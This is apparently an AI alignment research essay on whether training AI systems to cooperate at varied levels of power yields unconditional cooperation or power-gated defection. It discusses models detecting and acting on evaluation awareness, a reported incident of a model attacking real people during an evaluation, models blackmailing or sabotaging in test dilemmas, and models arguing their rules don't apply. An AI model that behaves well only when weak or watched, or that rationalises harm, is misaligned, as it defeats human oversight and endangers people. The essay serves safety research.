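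Developers could keep the episodes safe by giving the AI real but small power, such as sole control of a petty-cash account, or by confining its power to a game or a simulated company.

### Power from 0 to 10

Suppose an AI's power ranges from 0, where it can do nothing against people's wishes, to 10, where nobody can stop it. Developers train it equally often at each level from 0 to 6 and always reward cooperation. An AI that defects at level 4 and above loses reward at levels 4, 5 and 6, which make up three of every seven episodes. An AI that defects only at level 8 and above cooperates throughout training and earns the same reward as an unconditional cooperator.

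The value of the remedy depends on where the gates are likely to be. In the least favorable case of the one-bit code described earlier, the gated policies together are as probable as the unconditional one. If their half of the probability is spread evenly over gates at levels 1 to 10, training has this effect:

| Highest level trained | Gates that survive | Probability of the unconditional policy |
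|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10 | 50% |
| 6 | 7 to 10 | 71% |
| 8 | 9 and 10 | 83% |
| 10 | None | 100% |

Assuming an even spread of switching points is probably too optimistic. An AI that cooperates by calculation switches to defecting once defection becomes the better option for it, and for a large theft or an escape that point is likely to be high on the scale. If 90 percent of the gated policies' probability lay above level 6, training up to level 6 would raise the unconditional policy's probability only from 50 to 53 percent.

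### Effects beyond the trained range

Cooperation can also spread to power levels above those in training. The table uses the two-weight model again, with power coded from −1 at level 0 to +1 at level 10, and gives the smallest weights that produce log-odds of at least 4, or 98 percent cooperation, at every trained level.

| Highest level trained | Weight on the constant | Weight on power | Cooperation at level 10 |
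|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.94 | −1.76 | 76% |
| 4 | 3.85 | −0.77 | 96% |
| 5 or higher | 4 | 0 | 98% |

When the AI is always weak, a negative weight on power helps produce cooperation. Once training includes the upper half of the scale, the same weight would reduce cooperation there, so the smallest solution doesn't use it. In this model, training on half the range is enough to produce cooperation across all of it.

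That result holds only if the network represents power as a smooth quantity. A feature that switches on only at level 8 would keep its weight from pretraining.

Varying power also lets training correct a gate inherited from pretraining, provided the gate lies within the trained range. In the earlier example, the pretrained model cooperated 88 percent of the time when weak and 27 percent when strong. With supervised examples, each strong episode would push it toward cooperation about six times as hard as each weak one, because the model's error is larger when it is strong. Under reinforcement learning, the push would be only about twice as hard. A model that almost always defects when strong would hardly ever earn the reward for cooperating, so developers would do better to start with supervised examples.

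But real power has no single scale. Training with a cash account doesn't cover the ability to copy oneself to another company's servers. Carlsmith points out that an AI has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, which suggests keeping its real power close to the range that training covered. If nobody gives the AI more than level 7, a gate at 8 never takes effect. He also warns that each later increase in power is a new attempt, and that failure may be irreversible. Good behavior at level 7 would be some evidence that the training method works, but an AI with a gate at 8 would behave just as well at that level.

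### Recognizing staged power

Staged episodes could cover the whole scale of power, up to a simulated AI that runs a country. But a model may recognize them as staged, as Carlsmith warned, and recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute discusses this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

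There is some evidence that models not only consider the possibility that they are being evaluated but also act on it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task, saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, also reports that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of evaluation and decreased when they injected it.

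It is unclear how much this affects safety tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, but that Anthropic has published little about how those choices changed. Anthropic and AISI also disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in one set of tests. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) lists better training and awareness of the evaluation as the possible explanations.

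Developers can't solve the problem by discarding episodes where a model mentions a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

### What a reality gate costs

One reply is that "defect when powerful, but only if the power is real" needs an extra condition. If that condition adds 5 bits, the policy becomes 32 times less likely under the prior used earlier. This reply is fairly weak for current models, because a model that regularly generates text about whether it is in a test already has the concept, so the condition may need few bits.

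Mistakes could count more heavily against the weakness-dependent policy. Suppose the gate takes a staged episode for a real one 1 percent of the time, and the AI then defects and loses reward. Its chance of getting through 500 staged episodes without a mistake is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. That counts against the policy as much as 7 extra bits would. If the gate errs only once in 1,000 episodes, the chance is 61 percent and the penalty is less than 1 bit. Convincing episodes therefore do much more to favor the unconditional policy than numerous obvious ones. But gradient descent could respond to each mistake by making the AI better at recognizing staged episodes instead of less inclined to defect.

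An AI that cooperates only when it calculates that cooperating is its best option is also restrained by doubt about whether an opportunity to defect is real. In the earlier numerical example, the AI defects only if its chance of success is above 10 percent. If more than nine in ten apparent opportunities are staged and it can't tell which, its chance is below that threshold, so it cooperates. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) similarly predicts that AIs of intermediate power will hold back because any apparent chance of takeover might be a test.

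That proposal would keep AIs cooperating at even higher levels of power by training them to value each additional dollar less than the one before. In its main example, an AI would prefer a 51 percent chance of being paid about $394 to a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. But such an AI could still rebel if it became more confident of success than of payment. Doubt and risk aversion therefore raise the level of power at which calculated cooperation ends, but they don't make the AI cooperate unconditionally.

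The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as simulated, can be just as dangerous. In a security incident during an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Rewarding restraint in obviously staged episodes could help by teaching the model that being in a simulation doesn't excuse an attack.

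### Teaching the reason as well as the behavior

Developers can also train a model on reasons for cooperating, hoping the reasons will carry over to cases the training episodes don't cover. Anthropic's experience suggests this can work much better than training on demonstrations alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22 percent of the time. After training on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, it still did so 15 percent of the time. When the training responses also discussed the AI's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

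A very different set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked at least as well. Three million tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have), the misalignment rate was 19 percent.

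These results are a reason for caution about varied-power training that uses only demonstrations. An AI that has seen thousands of simulated rulers behave well might learn little beyond how to behave as a simulated ruler.

In one small experiment, stating a reason had a strong effect that is hard to interpret. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to box its answers to math questions. The model then boxed only 10.3 percent of its answers to other questions. When each training answer began with "I always put my final answer in" a box, the figure rose to 94.5 percent. But a neutral sentence, which said only that the question came from a larger set of problems, raised it to 62.5 percent, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Experiments on reasons therefore need a control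 with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Without one, researchers may attribute to the reason an effect that almost any added text would have had.

### "People can shut you down" or "it is right"

A reason for cooperating can depend on the model's weakness. "Cooperate because people can shut you down" stops applying once they can't. A model that learned this reason well and acted on it would have grounds to stop cooperating at power level 8, even if it had cooperated at every level up to 6. "Cooperate because it is right" doesn't mention power, so it still applies when the model gains power.

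Training data can easily mix the two. In one of the good responses that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the AI refuses to alter performance data. Its reasons include its opposition to deception and a warning that unauthorized changes are grounds for termination. Both reasons lead to the same refusal, but only the first would still apply to an AI that nobody could terminate.

Appeals to reciprocity are also ambiguous. Ali and a co-author discuss treating AIs well so that they respond in kind. They expect this to do little to constrain a misaligned superintelligence that no longer needs people, but think the habit could survive, just as people still keep dogs they don't need for hunting.

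The most direct evidence on whether the choice of reason matters is discouraging, because the reason given for the rules made little difference. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from a duty to support America. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps, the models trained on constitutions gave harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests, compared with 82 percent for a model without that training. After 120 steps, the difference between the trained and untrained models had nearly vanished.

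This experiment didn't test a weakness gate, because none of the three constitutions made obedience depend on people's power. The team also rewarded the models for breaking the rules, whereas varying power would test what a model does when the reason for a rule no longer applies. A closer test would take the model whose rule against harm is justified by the world's trust in American AI and offer it a harmful act that could not affect that trust.

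An AI can also reinterpret a principled reason for cooperating. By the end of the reinforcement learning, the models with character training gave 92 percent of their harmful answers after arguing that their rules didn't apply. One described a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon". A powerful AI rewarded for taking control might similarly learn to argue that taking control was right.

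Later training can also weaken what a model has learned from reasons. Kutasov and colleagues found their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, but in de la Fuente and Conmy's tests on a larger model, further fine-tuning on harmless material could erase a trained alignment behavior. The behavior survived better if developers had also trained the model on documents describing the intended values, or had mixed its own ordinary answers into the training data.

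### From one game to another

Games are an easy way to find out what a model has learned from cooperation training. Rules that produce the same moves against a cooperative partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma lead to different behavior against a defector, or when the model decides how much of a sum to give to someone who has no say. As an example, we can use the earlier payoffs for tit-for-tat and assume that each dollar given away triples.

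| Rule learned | Repeated game with a constant defector | Sole control of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the cooperative option | Cooperates | Gives, if it recognizes giving as cooperation |
| Copy the partner's last move | Defects | Has no move to copy |
| Maximize the total for both players | Cooperates | Gives everything |
| Maximize its own total | Defects | Keeps everything |

The reciprocating model from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* defected against a constant defector, which excludes the rules in the first and third rows but not the other two. Giving the model sole control of the money would better distinguish between those two, and it is also the test that most resembles a gain in power. A model that had learned only to reciprocate would have no trained response to that situation, so its behavior would depend largely on pretraining.

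The test games must also remove the partner's ability to retaliate, as a last round does, because otherwise a calculating model could cooperate in all of them.

### An experiment with three matched models

Researchers could test the effect of varied power directly by fine-tuning copies of one open-weight model in three ways. Power, on the scale from 0 to 10, could be the share of a partner's money that the model can take without permission. As that share grows, the partner would become less able to veto or punish the taking.

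| Training | Power in training | What earns reward | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant power | Always 1 | Cooperation | Which policy the model learns when reward can't decide |
| Varied power, cooperation | 0 to 6 | Cooperation at every level | Whether cooperation spreads above the trained range |
| Varied power, defection | 0 to 6 | Cooperation up to 3, defection from 4 | Whether the model can learn a gate and the test can detect it |

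All three models would then play new games at every level from 0 to 10, including some in which the partner can't retaliate. The model rewarded for defection is an essential check. If it still cooperated at level 8, it might have failed to detect who held the power, and the constant-power model's cooperation at that level would be weak evidence of an unconditional policy.

Researchers would also have to test the model before fine-tuning, to separate what it learns in fine-tuning from what it already learned from human writing. Suppose it starts at 50 percent cooperation at every level, and training at constant power raises this to 98 percent at level 1 and 88 percent at level 8. In log-odds, the gains are about 4 and 2, so transfer is about one half. If cooperation at level 8 stayed at 50 percent, the training would not have transferred to that level. If it fell well below 50 percent, training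 at constant power would have created a gate, which would be strong evidence against a general bias toward unconditional cooperation.

The training runs should match in everything except power and reward. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a related experiment on the order of training. It would keep the number of updates and the batch size the same when comparing ways of using past data, and both controls make sense here. It would also run its two kinds of training in both orders, which could show whether early cooperation training survives later rewards for defection. The constant-power episodes should vary in some irrelevant respect, such as the currency, because variety alone can improve generalization. Kutasov and colleagues found that merely adding descriptions of tools the model had no use for made safety training more effective.

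Each level of power should appear equally often in emails, games and tool-based tasks, so that the models don't rely on format. Researchers could then repeat all three kinds of training in four versions, with no stated reason, with "because people can shut you down", with "because it is right", and with a neutral sentence. If the reason itself matters, the two stated reasons should produce similar cooperation at low power and different cooperation at levels 7 to 10.

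About 430 test episodes per model would usually be enough to distinguish 95 percent cooperation from 90 percent. But they would describe only one training run, and when reward doesn't determine a preference, a different random seed can reverse it, as happened with color and shape. Ten or more runs of each kind would be more informative than thousands of extra test episodes on a single model. Repeating some tests with a line stating that the environment measures behavior, as peralice did, would show whether the models also treat measured and unmeasured power differently.
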